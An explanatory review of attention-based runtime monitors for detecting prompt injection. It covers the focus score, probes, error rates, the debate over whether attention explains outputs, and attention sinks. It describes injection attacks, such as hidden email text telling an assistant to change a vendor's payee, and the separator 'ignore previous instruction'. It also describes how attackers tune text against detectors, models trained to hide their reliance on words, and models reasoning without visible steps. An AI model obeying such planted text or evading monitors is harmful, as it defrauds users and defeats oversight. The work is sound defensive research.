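# Attention patterns as triggers for runtime safety monitoring

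## What attention weights are and what a monitor asks of them

A language model processes text in small pieces, and its attention weights set how much each step draws on each earlier piece. Some safety tools read these weights and raise an alarm when the pattern looks abnormal, for example when weight shifts from the user's instruction to text that a third party has planted. These tools are one type of runtime monitor, a system that checks a model's inputs, internal state or outputs while people are using it.

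An office assistant that uses a language model to summarise incoming email might receive an invoice containing text that human readers can't see. The hidden text is an instruction to add a priority item to the summary: change the payment details on file for this vendor. If the assistant complies, an employee who trusts the summary may wire money to the attacker. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* that the security company Barracuda has described such an email. Attackers often hide such text in HTML comments, invisible styling, encoded data or zero-width characters.

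A monitor on this assistant has only a short interval to work in, after the model has processed the email and before the summary reaches the employee. In that time it computes a score from some signal and compares the score with a threshold. The signal is a trigger if the monitor acts when the threshold is crossed. The monitor may block the summary, send the case to a slower and more resource-intensive check, or just log it. The UK AI Security Institute's introduction to monitoring, *Technical primer* (2026), likewise describes monitors that set off automated safeguards or human review. The stakes are higher for agents, which carry out long tasks by calling other software. For these systems, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) describes blocking harmful actions before they take effect as a core approach.

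### Prompt injection

The invoice is an example of prompt injection, an attack in which an instruction hidden in the model's input data is meant to replace the user's instruction. *Attention Tracker* (Hung, Ko and colleagues, 2024) defines the attack as starting with a target task, which has an instruction and some data. The attacker inserts into the data a separator, such as "ignore previous instruction", followed by an instruction for a different task, and the application performs that task instead. In the paper's example, the user wants to know the attitude of a sentence, and the inserted text makes the model print "hacked".

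The attack works because a model receives instructions and data as one run of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. Sometimes the user is the attacker and types the injection directly. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kawasaki and Lee, 2026) studies the indirect form, in which the planted text comes in through an email, a web page or a database record, and the user may never see it. Barracuda recommends removing hidden elements before content reaches the model. That would have helped with the invoice, but an attacker can also write the instruction in plain view, in the middle of a long document that nobody reads in full.

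### How one head computes its weights

Before a model processes an email, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains many attention heads that work in parallel, and each head computes its own attention weights.

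A head derives three further vectors from each token's vector: a query, a key and a value. To process the current token, it compares that token's query *q* with the key *k* of every token so far, the current one included. The comparison is a dot product: multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results. The head divides each dot product by the square root of *d*, the length of the vectors, so that longer vectors do not produce ever larger scores. Then it applies a function known as the softmax:

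αᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ / √d) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ / √d)

Here αᵢ is the attention weight on token *i*, and the sum in the denominator runs over the tokens from the first to the current one. The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the weights add up to 1. The head then averages the value vectors, weighted by αᵢ, and passes the result to the rest of the model.

Suppose a five-token prompt consists of the instruction "Summarise this" and the data "invoice attached" followed by a full stop. The vectors have four components, so √d is 2, and the head is processing the last token. The calculation below uses invented dot products.

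| Token | Part of the prompt | q·k | Divided by 2 | Exponential | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise | instruction | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.50 |
| this | instruction | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.18 |
| invoice | data | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.18 |
| attached | data | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| . | data | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.07 |

The exponentials add up to 14.83, and each weight is one exponential divided by that total. The instruction receives 0.50 + 0.18 = 0.68 of the head's attention and the data receives 0.32.

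Suppose an attacker replaces the data with "change payee" and a full stop, and the five dot products become 2, 0, 4, 2 and 0. The same arithmetic gives weights of 0.18, 0.07, 0.50, 0.18 and 0.07. The instruction's share drops to 0.25 and the data's rises to 0.75. An attention-based detector looks for this kind of drop. The focus score, which Hung and colleagues built on it, averages the instruction's share over a selected group of heads.

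Real prompts also contain tokens that belong to neither part, such as formatting markers, which take up some of the attention. Hung and colleagues' paper adds up the weight on the instruction. Kawasaki and Lee divide that sum by the total weight on instruction and data, as they found the method's published code does. If formatting markers took half of the head's attention in the harmless example and the rest were split in the same proportions as before, the plain sum would fall from 0.68 to 0.34, while the ratio would stay at 0.68.

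Prompt length also affects an instruction's share of the attention, because the weights always add up to 1. If every token had the same score, a 10-token instruction would receive half the attention in a prompt with 10 tokens of data, but only 1% in a prompt with 990 tokens of data. A long, benign document can therefore lower the instruction's share, unless the head scores the instruction's tokens high enough to compensate.

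There are also many weights to choose from. A small Qwen model that Kawasaki and Lee tested has 336 heads, so a 2,000-token prompt yields 672,000 weights at the last token alone. Hung and colleagues use the last token of the prompt because it has the most direct influence on the output. Even there, a weight measures only how much of one token's value vector enters one head's average. It doesn't show what that vector contained or what the later layers did with the result, and researchers dispute how much, if at all, attention weights explain a model's output.

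### Three kinds of monitor

Attention weights are one of several signals a monitor can use. The two main alternatives to monitoring them are probes and text classifiers. A probe is a small classifier trained on the model's hidden activations (the vectors that pass from layer to layer). A text classifier is a separate model that judges only the text.

| Monitor | What it reads | When it can act | Access it needs |
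|---|---|---|---|
| Attention-based detector | The model's own attention weights | As soon as the model has processed the prompt, before the first word of the reply | The internal state of the running model |
| Probe | The model's hidden activations | At the same point, and again as the reply grows | The internal state of the running model |
| Text classifier | The prompt (input classifier) or the response (output classifier) | Before the model runs, or once there is a response to read | The text only |

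A company that runs the model itself can use all three, while one that rents a model through another firm's interface usually sees only the input and output text and so can use only text classifiers.

Probes are attractive because they need little extra computation. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise conversations in which a model's answer could lead to serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. They used the activations from layer 31 of the 80 layers in Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. The model already had to compute those activations to answer, so the probe added almost no computation. By their estimate, it needed about a millionth of the computation of the text classifiers they compared it with, which were language models either retrained for the task or just prompted.

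For the invoice, an input classifier would read the hidden block. It has a good chance of catching the attack if the block contains "ignore previous instructions" and a worse one if the attacker has written bland office prose. Kawasaki and Lee argue that classifiers trained on known attacks are brittle in this way. An output classifier would read the summary, but a line about new payment details could also come from a legitimate invoice. An attention-based detector ignores the wording and uses only where the attention weight went. In principle, it could therefore catch a phrasing that nobody has used before, but this has to be tested experimentally.

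Interest in internal signals has grown partly because the text a model writes is becoming a poorer guide to how the model works. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that take a strong competition student about 40 minutes without writing any steps, whereas earlier models had managed problems that take about 6 minutes.

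In this literature, an "attention probe" is usually a probe that reads the model's activations, not its attention weights. On a long conversation, a probe must combine one activation vector per token into a single verdict. It can use the plain mean, the highest score, or only the last token. McKenzie and colleagues' Attention Probe uses a weighted average, with weights from a function the researchers trained for the purpose. These weights show which tokens help the probe sort its training examples, but they carry no direct information about where the model's own heads attend. Good results for attention probes are therefore evidence for probes, but not evidence for or against attention-based detectors.

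### Scores, thresholds and errors

Any of these monitors can reduce an input to one score, with higher scores meaning more suspicious. For a single head, the score could be 1 minus the instruction's share of the attention, which gives 0.32 for the harmless prompt above and 0.75 for the attack. Suppose such a detector has scored ten emails, five of them attacks.

- Attacks: 0.91, 0.82, 0.75, 0.58, 0.40
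- Benign emails: 0.66, 0.47, 0.32, 0.25, 0.12

The operator picks a threshold, and any email that scores above it sets off the trigger. At that threshold, the false-positive rate is the share of benign emails the detector flags, and the false-negative rate is the share of attacks it misses.

| Threshold | Benign emails flagged | False-positive rate | Attacks missed | False-negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
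| 0.35 | 2 of 5 | 40% | 0 of 5 | 0% |
| 0.50 | 1 of 5 | 20% | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| 0.70 | 0 of 5 | 0% | 2 of 5 | 40% |

No threshold classifies all ten correctly, because one benign email scores higher than two of the attacks. Any threshold low enough to catch either of those attacks also flags the benign email.

To measure a detector without choosing a threshold, researchers usually use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen attack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen benign input. Five attacks and five benign emails make 25 pairs. The three highest-scoring attacks outscore all five benign emails, the attack at 0.58 outscores four, and the attack at 0.40 outscores three. The attack therefore scores higher in 22 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.88. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking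 gives 1.0.

AUROC is convenient for comparing detectors, and most papers on the subject report it first. But it can make a detector look better than it would be in use, because it averages over every possible threshold, including many that flag far more benign inputs than any operator would accept. McKenzie and colleagues' favoured probe averaged an AUROC above 0.95 on their development datasets. At a 1% false-positive rate, however, their best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes conversations, and the best language model they compared it with caught 55%.

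### What reliability requires

A trigger needs a low miss rate at a false-alarm rate its operator can accept. The acceptable rate depends on how rare attacks are and what the trigger does. Suppose a company receives 100,000 emails a day and one in a thousand contains an injection. A detector with a 20% miss rate and a 1% false-alarm rate catches 80 of the 100 attacks and also flags 999 legitimate emails. If the trigger blocks every flagged email, the company loses those 999 emails every day and will probably switch the detector off. If the trigger sends flagged emails to a second check, that check has to examine only 1,079 emails instead of 100,000.

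McKenzie and colleagues make a similar distinction. They judge that neither their probes nor most of the language models they tested could be used alone where false alarms directly affect users. For a first filter, where a false alarm only uses some extra computation, they think a false-positive rate of 20 to 40% may be acceptable, and at that level their probes caught far more. In their setup, a probe scores every conversation, and a larger classifier also scores those nearest the middle of the probe's ranking, whose two scores are then averaged. This combination did better than either part alone for the same amount of computation.

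The error rates also have to hold on unfamiliar inputs. An operator sets the threshold on labelled examples, as Kawasaki and Lee describe, but later inputs may differ from those examples. Researchers call this distribution shift, and it can cause new errors even if the detector's ranking stays intact. If a run of longer emails raised all ten scores above by 0.05, every attack would keep its place relative to every benign email, so the AUROC would still be 0.88. But the benign email that scored 0.47 would now score 0.52, and at the threshold of 0.50 the false-positive rate would double to 40%. A worse shift would also change the ranking, and no new threshold could correct that.

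Finally, attackers try to evade the detector. In the set of ten, the attack that scores 0.40 already falls below a threshold of 0.50, and an attacker who found that wording would use it again. Barracuda's advice to watch for repeated injection attempts helps only when the attacker has to experiment on the live system, where failures leave a record. An attacker with a copy of an openly available model can rewrite the planted text in private, checking the score each time, until the text scores low and the assistant still obeys it. Tests on a fixed collection of old attacks leave out this search, so a test against determined opponents has to measure the miss rate on adaptive attacks, which attackers design with knowledge of the detector.

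## Experiments on whether attention explains a model's output

The dispute over whether attention weights explain a model's output began in 2019, with models that were tiny by today's standards. Most of the experiments used recurrent classifiers. A recurrent network processes a text word by word, usually in both directions, and builds a vector called a hidden state for each word. An attention layer gives each hidden state a weight, and a final layer uses the weighted average to make a prediction, such as whether a film review is positive. Researchers often coloured the words by weight and presented the result as an explanation of the prediction.

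Such a picture may be plausible, meaning that people find it convincing, without being faithful. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (Chrysostomou and Aletras, 2021) calls an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning behind the prediction. A picture that highlights the words "waste of time" in a bad review is plausible whether or not the network relied on them. The 2019 experiments tested whether such pictures were also faithful.

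### Shuffling, replacing and deleting weights

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that attention weights that faithfully explain a model's output should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and that different weights should lead to different outputs. They tested both expectations on film reviews, news articles, hospital discharge notes, question answering and pairs of sentences.

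They compared attention with two other measures: gradients, which show how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in a word's input, and leave-one-out scores, which show how far the output moves when the word is deleted. They ranked the words of each text by attention and by each measure, then computed a rank correlation, where 0 means no correspondence and 1 means the same order. On long film reviews, attention correlated with gradients at about 0.37 and with leave-one-out scores at about 0.30. On posts about hockey and baseball, both figures were around 0.1. With a simpler network that processes each word separately, the correlation with gradients on the film reviews rose to about 0.65.

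Jain and Wallace then changed the weights and left the rest of the network alone. They shuffled each text's weights 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. In many texts, shuffling barely changed the output even though one word had a very large weight. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering), and often found some. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the replacement weights highlighted "was", with essentially the same output. They pointed out that the two words cannot both be responsible for that output.

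The notes of patients with diabetes were an exception. Changing the attention weights for these notes changed the model's output, probably because a few words in such a note determine the diagnosis and the model needs to identify them.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set some of a classifier's attention weights to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1 and checked whether the decision changed. Zeroing the largest weight usually had more effect than zeroing a random one. But in 84 to 90% of documents, neither changed the decision of their main type of model.

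Serrano and Smith deleted attention weights, starting with the largest, until the model's decision flipped. If the weights ranked importance well, few deletions should have been enough. They often had to delete a large share of the weights, and deleting them in order of gradient flipped the decision sooner. In every model whose network mixed information between words, the gradient ranking needed fewer deletions on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention ranking did. They concluded that attention "noisily predicts" importance but is not a fail-safe indicator of it.

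The sceptics' case is strongest when someone has to act on an attention map. A doctor who sees three highlighted words will assume the model based its output on them. If the model would have given the same output with three other words highlighted, the doctor has learned nothing about why it gave that output, and cannot tell this from the map. *Staying True to Your Word* (Tutek and Šnajder, 2020) cites an even stricter position from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, that if even a small fraction of a model's explanations are wrong, nobody can trust the others.

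### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the comparison with gradients convincing but objected to how Jain and Wallace replaced the attention weights. A trained network computes these weights with parameters learned jointly with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace bypassed those parameters and searched for new weights separately for each text, and no trained model had produced the weights they found. An average film review in their data has 179 words and the model's output is a single number, so, unsurprisingly, many sets of weights produce it. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a set of weights can be *an* explanation without being the only one.

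"Attention is not not Explanation" proposed four tests, one of which fixed all the attention weights to be equal and retrained the classifier. On two news datasets, this lowered F1, a measure of accuracy on which 1.0 is perfect, by less than 0.01, so the classifier did not need attention there. The paper argues that experiments with changed weights on those datasets are therefore weak evidence about whether attention explains a model's output. On the diabetes notes, F1 dropped from 0.775 to 0.706.

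Another test measured how much the attention weights vary with the random starting point alone, by training the same classifier eight times. The weights were surprisingly stable on short film-review sentences but varied widely between runs on notes of patients without diabetes. This variation makes the very different weights that Jain and Wallace found on those notes less remarkable.

Wiegreffe and Pinter used the diagnostic test to check whether the attention weights are useful to another model. They took a simple network that processes each word in isolation and made it combine the words using weights from outside the network. The table gives the simple network's F1 scores. The last column uses weights from an "adversary", a complete network that they trained to make the same predictions as the original with attention as different as possible.

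| Dataset | Equal weights | Weights the simple network learned itself | Weights from the recurrent classifier | Weights from the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes notes | 0.404 | 0.699 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia notes | 0.873 | 0.920 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Film-review sentences | 0.812 | 0.817 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| Long film reviews | 0.863 | 0.888 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

The simple network performed better with the recurrent classifier's attention weights than with weights it learned itself. The adversary's weights led to worse performance than equal weights on both film-review datasets, but slightly better performance than the recurrent classifier's weights on the anaemia notes.

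The fourth test was training the adversary. On long film reviews, it matched the original classifier's F1 with clearly different attention, so a trained model can reach the same predictions with different attention weights. But its attention could not differ from the original's as much as in Jain and Wallace's text-by-text search without its predictions changing too.

The defenders' best argument is that attention should be judged by weights that a trained model would actually compute. By that standard, the learned weights contain information about which words matter, and a different model can use it. Wiegreffe and Pinter claimed no more than that. They confirmed that alternative weights exist in some tasks and wrote that this should give pause to anyone who wants one true, faithful interpretation from attention.

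Later work weakened one of the sceptics' tests, which checked whether attention correlates with other methods for scoring the importance of words. *Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2021) compared five more recent methods and found that they disagreed with each other, with an average rank correlation of 0.27. On DistilBERT, a small transformer, they correlated less with each other (0.11) than with attention (0.17). A low correlation with another method is therefore weak evidence against attention as an explanation, because there is no agreed ranking to compare it with.

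An attention weight is never negative, so it can't distinguish a word that supports the model's answer from one that counts against it. In *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) removed the input with the largest weight and checked whether the model became less confident, as it should if that input had supported its answer. The model became more confident in 31% of cases on restaurant and business reviews, 28% on news and 40% on questions about images. Multiplying each weight by its gradient, which can be negative, cut these rates to 2%, 3% and 6%.

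On this evidence, raw attention in these classifiers was informative but not a faithful explanation that anyone could rely on for a single output.

### Models trained to show misleading attention

The experiments so far used models whose developers were not trying to mislead anyone. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) showed that a developer can train a model to give almost no attention to chosen words while still using them. One task was to distinguish surgeons from other physicians by their biographies, in data where gender was a useful clue. With normal training, BERT, an early transformer from Google, scored 97.2% and gave gendered words 13.9% of its attention, averaged over the heads examined. When trained to give those words little attention, it still scored 97.2%, but their share of attention fell to about 0.01%. A version that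 never saw the gendered words scored 95.0%.

Pruthi and colleagues also showed three graduate students biographies coloured to show the attention of recurrent models trained on this task. The students judged that gender had influenced 66% of the predictions when the model's attention was normal and none when it was manipulated, although the manipulated model also relied on gender.

This result matters for a company that takes a model from a supplier it doesn't trust. It does not describe an ordinary prompt injection, because someone who only plants text in an email cannot retrain the assistant's model. It also means that a model won't necessarily show substantial attention to a piece of text it uses.

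### Why a large weight can mean little

A head multiplies each weight by a vector, so a word's contribution depends on the length of its vector as well as its weight. In the earlier example of the harmless email, the head gave a weight of 0.50 to "Summarise" and 0.18 to "invoice". If the vector for "Summarise" has length 0.2 and the one for "invoice" has length 2, their contributions to the sum have lengths 0.50 × 0.2 = 0.10 and 0.18 × 2 = 0.36. "Invoice" then contributes more than three times as much as "Summarise", despite its smaller weight.

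Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured attention weights and vector lengths in BERT on 992 passages from Wikipedia. Earlier work had found that BERT gives very large weights to full stops, commas and the separator tokens that mark the end of a passage. Kobayashi and colleagues found that these tokens contribute little because their vectors are so short. For separator tokens, the rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69, meaning that tokens with larger weights tended to have shorter vectors. BERT also seems to limit the contribution of very common words by shortening their vectors rather than reducing their weights.

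Another problem is that an attention weight applies to a position in the text, and the vector at that position may contain information from many other words by the time a head reads it. Pruthi and colleagues tested a manipulated recurrent model that identified a person's gender from a biography. When they set its attention weights on gendered words to zero, it still classified over 99% of the biographies correctly, because the information had already moved to neighbouring positions. Accuracy fell to about 50% in a model that did not mix information between positions.

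Tutek and Šnajder used mixing to explain why Jain and Wallace could shuffle weights so freely. In these classifiers, the score behind the verdict is a weighted average of the scores that each hidden state would give on its own:

p = Σᵢ αᵢ pᵢ

Here αᵢ is the weight on word *i* and pᵢ is the score from that word's hidden state alone. The weights add up to 1, so if every pᵢ is close to the same number, the average is too, whatever the weights are. Tutek and Šnajder found that many hidden states did already carry nearly the final prediction. When they trained the network to keep each hidden state close to its own word, shuffling the weights did far more damage. On long film reviews, shuffling lowered F1 by 43 points (out of 100) instead of 13, while the unshuffled score fell only from 88.3 to 87.1. So the insensitivity to weights came at least partly from the underlying recurrent network, and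 training could reduce it.

Chrysostomou and Aletras addressed the same problem by adding a context-independent score for each word, and they included BERT in their tests. Their method found influential words more often when they ranked words by attention multiplied by gradient. But when they ranked words by attention alone, the method made removing the top word slightly less likely to flip the decision.

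Transformers mix information between positions at every layer, but in most current language models it can only move from earlier tokens to later ones. The positions of the user's instruction can therefore contain information from text planted in an email only if the instruction comes after the email. In that case, a head could place all its weight on the instruction and still pick up what the attacker wrote, which an injection detector based on attention weights could miss.

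#### Attention sinks

Attention sinks are tokens that attract heavy attention from nearly all later positions, regardless of the tokens' meaning. The sink is often the first token of the text. A head's weights always add up to 1, so a head with no relevant information to collect must still put its weight somewhere. *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a 2026 survey, describes this as a widely discussed explanation of sinks. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) cites earlier evidence that sinks appear even in sequences of random tokens, and found that in Llama-2-7B the weight on the first token jumps at around the second layer.

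*On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) reports that the main sink tokens in the chat version of that model have much smaller value vectors than other tokens, so the large attention weight they receive carries little content. Some models also form sinks in their middle layers. In a DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters, certain tokens look ordinary until layer 22 and then start to behave like sinks.

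A sink can wrongly raise or lower a detector's score, depending on where it is. If the first token of the instruction is a sink that takes 60% of a head's weight, the instruction's share cannot fall below 0.60, even if all the remaining weight goes to the attacker's text. If a comma in the email becomes a sink, the instruction's share drops even though there is no attack. In *AgentWatcher* (2026), a prompt injection monitor that uses attention to trace an agent's action back to the text that led to it, some tokens of a malicious instruction receive low weights, while sink tokens receive disproportionately high ones.

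An operator cannot fix this once for all models. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traced the sink in that model to three interacting components and noted that other models have sinks despite lacking one or another of these components, so the mechanism must differ between architectures. Developers are also trying to eliminate sinks, and *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) lists attempts that change the softmax or gate the value vectors. A threshold tuned on a model with strong sinks may therefore be useless on its successor.

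### What tests on language models add

The 2019 experiments deleted or rearranged weights in classifiers with one attention layer. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (Dangal and Shakya, 2026) reports a comparable test on models that generate text. The paper presents evidence that grammatical tokens (articles, prepositions and punctuation) help a model retain earlier context. For example, inserting commas at clause boundaries improved the model's predictions 40 to 80 tokens later. If these tokens help because of the attention they receive, giving them more attention should help further.

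Dangal and Shakya added a constant to the attention scores of these tokens before the softmax, in every head and every layer. At the strongest setting, average attention to the tokens rose by 16 to 24% where they measured it. Performance did not improve on GPT-2 or a 1-billion-parameter Llama. It appeared to get worse on a 3-billion-parameter Llama, and gains and losses roughly cancelled out on OPT-1.3B. They concluded that the tokens contribute through the computation in their hidden states, not through how much attention they receive.

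They also found that average attention was 82 to 92% lower at 80 tokens back than at five tokens back, depending on the model. A faster decline with distance did not predict worse recall of facts from the text.

Dangal and Shakya call their answer decisively negative, which is more than the experiment can support. The largest model had 3.2 billion parameters, and the two Llama models each had only two random seeds. In one model, the average weight on a token rose only from 0.0113 to 0.0131, although the increase sounds large as a percentage. They confirmed the change at a distance of five tokens, while the null results concern distances of 40 to 90. Because the push was applied equally to every head, the experiment gives little evidence about what would happen if someone changed only the few heads that do a particular job. It does show that average attention can change measurably without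 improving the model's performance, in transformers as well as in recurrent classifiers.

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined instructions not to use a particular word and found that a model paid almost the same attention to the prohibition whether it obeyed or not. The comparison used attention at the moment of decision, averaged over heads, in cases where the model had a strong tendency to write the forbidden word. The words "Do not" received a weight of 0.006 in both successes and failures, while the forbidden word inside the instruction received 0.012 in successes and 0.011 in failures. An alarm based on those averages would have done no better than guessing.

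This experiment is more relevant to monitoring than the others because it compares attention between two groups of cases that a monitor would need to tell apart. It doesn't show that attention fails to detect prompt injection, where the competing instruction is in a different part of the prompt. Averaging over all heads could also hide a few whose attention does differ between the groups.

### Explanation, indicator and cause

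People who say that attention "shows what a model is doing" may mean any of three things, and each needs different evidence.

People who make claims about attention may mean that it explains a single output, for example that the heavily weighted tokens produced a particular summary. Serrano and Smith tested this by deleting attention weights, and Liu and colleagues tested it by removing the input with the highest weight.

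They may mean that attention indicates a condition, such as an attack. That is, across many cases, some measure of attention tends to be lower or higher when an attack is present than when it is absent. Testing this statistical claim requires labelled attacks and labelled benign inputs, and the result is an AUROC or a pair of error rates.

Or they may mean that attention is a cause of behaviour. If so, changing only the attention weights should change the output in a predictable way. Jain and Wallace tested this by shuffling the weights, and Dangal and Shakya tested it by adding a constant.

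A trigger only needs attention to be an indicator. Its error rates depend on the scores that attacks and benign inputs receive, not on how the model arrives at its output. In the earlier example of ten emails, the detector had an AUROC of 0.88. Suppose Jain and Wallace's result held fully for that assistant, so that shuffled weights would have led to the same ten summaries. The ten scores and the AUROC would still be the same, because the detector uses the weights that the model did compute.

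A faithful explanation would not be enough for a good trigger either. Suppose a user asks the assistant to carry out the steps in an attached checklist. The model's attention moves from the request to the checklist, and the output does come from the checklist. The attention weights explain the output faithfully, but a detector that looks for attention leaving the instruction raises a false alarm.

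So neither "Attention is not Explanation" nor Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply settles whether attention-based detectors work. The reasons why attention weights mislead still matter, because they are sources of error. Sinks and weights on very short vectors both add noise to the detector's score. If that noise is small compared with the difference in scores between attacks and benign inputs, the trigger still works.

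A detector that reads certain attention heads can score well on a test set for different reasons, and the reason matters when the inputs change. The model may be able to obey planted text only if those heads collect information from it. Or most attacks in the test set may contain a phrase like "ignore previous instruction", and the heads may react to the phrase whether or not the model goes on to obey. The AUROC on that test set could be identical in both cases. If an attack is politely worded and omits the phrase, the detector should still raise the alarm in the first case, but may not in the second.

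An experiment could test whether the shift in attention causes the attack to succeed or is only a by-product. On prompts where the attack succeeds, researchers would restore the original instruction's normal share of attention in the selected heads and check whether the model returns to the user's task. If the model still follows the attacker's instruction, the shift was a by-product. If it returns to the user's task, there is some reason to expect the signal to keep working when attacks are worded differently.

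A shift in attention can be a dependable sign that a model will obey an attacker's instructions, even if the shift is only a by-product. Some earlier step in the model might produce both the shift and the obedience, much as falling air pressure lies behind both a barometer's drop and the storm that follows. The barometer is useful even though forcing its needle back up would not prevent the storm. But an attacker can search for text that makes the model obey without shifting its attention, and if the shift is a mere by-product, nothing guarantees that the search will fail.

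If the heads cause the model to obey the planted text, the detector is harder to evade, since wording that lowers the heads' attention to that text also tends to weaken the attack. The protection is only partial, because the planted instruction might still affect the output through heads the detector does not monitor, or through a small attention weight on a large value vector.

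## Benchmark tests of attention-based detectors for prompt injection

Attention-based detectors differ mainly in which attention weights they use and how they classify inputs from those weights. Attention Tracker, for which Hung and colleagues devised the focus score, is one of the simplest, and later papers often use it as a baseline.

### How Attention Tracker computes its score

Attention Tracker adds up each head's attention weights from the last prompt token to the instruction, so the operator has to know which part of the prompt is the instruction and which part is data. The company behind an email assistant knows this because its own software combines the instruction and the data into the prompt.

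Most heads are no use for detection, so the method first picks a few in a one-off calibration. Hung and colleagues had GPT-4 write 30 random sentences and put an instruction to say a random word in front of each. These were the normal prompts. To make the attack prompts, they added a line to the end of the same sentences telling the model to ignore the previous instruction and say some other word. Each head then has a set of normal values and a set of attack values, and the method keeps the head if

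μ_normal − k·σ_normal > μ_attack + k·σ_attack

Here μ is the mean of the head's attention to the instruction, σ is its standard deviation, and k, which is 4 by default, sets how strict the rule is.

Suppose one head gives the instruction an average of 0.70 of its attention on normal prompts and 0.30 on attack prompts, with standard deviations of 0.03 and 0.05. The left side is 0.70 − 0.12 = 0.58 and the right side is 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.50, so the head passes. A second head has the same means, but both standard deviations are 0.08. Its left side is 0.38 and its right side is 0.62, so it fails. Its attention to the instruction falls by the same average amount, but varies too much between prompts to be reliable for a single prompt.

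The focus score is the average over the selected heads:

FS = (1/|H|) Σₕ Aₕ(instruction)

H is the set of selected heads, |H| is their number, and Aₕ(instruction) is the total weight that head *h* gives to the instruction. Kawasaki and Lee found that the public code instead uses the ratio Aₕ(instruction) / (Aₕ(instruction) + Aₕ(data)). The two versions give different scores, so an operator cannot reuse a threshold set for one with the other. With either version, the detector rejects the prompt if the score falls below the threshold.

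### Results on two benchmarks

Hung and colleagues tested the method on five open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Their first benchmark, Open-Prompt-Injection, has 2,000 prompts that combine five ordinary language tasks, such as grammar correction and spam detection, with standard attacks. The method's AUROC was 1.00 on four models and 0.99 on the fifth. On the second benchmark, a public collection from deepset, it ranged from 0.97 to 0.99. Two text classifiers were less consistent across the two benchmarks. Meta's Prompt-Guard scored 0.97 on the first and 0.75 on the second, while Protect AI's detector scored 0.69 and 0.90.

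The deepset result is less realistic than it looks because the collection contains no instructions for an application to follow. The researchers instead put "Say xxxxxx" in front of every prompt, almost the same instruction they had used to choose the heads. The exact wording seems to matter little, since the AUROC stayed between 0.89 and 0.97 when they tried 13 other openings with a small Qwen model, including questions, plain statements and a string of random letters. But the test measures whether a text draws attention away from a dummy sentence, with no real task for the attack to replace.

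The choice of heads matters a great deal. The table shows the results on the deepset data when Hung and colleagues varied k on Llama3, which has 1,024 heads. The head counts are calculated from the percentages in the paper.

| Selection rule | Share of heads kept | Approximate number of heads | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All heads | 100% | 1,024 | 0.821 |
| k = 1 | 42.8% | 438 | 0.825 |
| k = 2 | 10.4% | 106 | 0.906 |
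| k = 3 | 2.1% | 22 | 0.985 |
| k = 4 | 0.3% | 3 | 0.986 |
| k = 5 | 0.1% | 1 | 0.869 |

Averaging over every head hides much of the signal. The best setting used about three heads. These comparisons used the same data as the main result, so 0.986 may be slightly too high, although k = 3 did almost as well with seven times as many heads. An operator would probably be safer with those 22 heads than with three, since going from three heads to one lowered the score by more than 0.11.

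Long documents could dilute a score based on shares of attention. Hung and colleagues lengthened the data while keeping the instruction the same and found that the focus score fell, but far less than in proportion to the length. The selected heads apparently give the instruction's tokens high enough attention scores to offset most of the dilution, at least over the lengths they tried.

They also argue that the shift of attention is why prompt injection works. Their evidence is that total attention to the instruction, summed over all heads, was lower for the types of attack that succeeded more often. This is a correlation across a handful of attack types. The strongest type, the combined attack, strings together special characters, a fake answer to the original task and an order to ignore earlier instructions. It therefore adds more text than a bare instruction does, and more conspicuous text,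 either of which could draw attention whether or not the model obeys. The paper reports no experiment in which restoring attention to the instruction made an attack fail.

### Is an attack present, and will it work?

A prompt can contain an attack that doesn't work. If an email assistant summarizing an invoice ignores hidden text that tells it to change a vendor's payment details, the summary is fine, and a monitor that blocks it achieves nothing. The detector in *BASIS* (Qin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) first estimates whether the data contains a planted instruction, and then whether the model will obey it.

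For every head, BASIS computes what its developers call the attention competition ratio:

ρ = S_ins / (S_ins + S_data + ε)

S_ins and S_data are the total attention weights from the last prompt token to the instruction and to the data, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The ratio is nearly the same as the one in Attention Tracker's public code, but BASIS keeps a separate value for each head instead of averaging a selected few, and training determines which heads to use.

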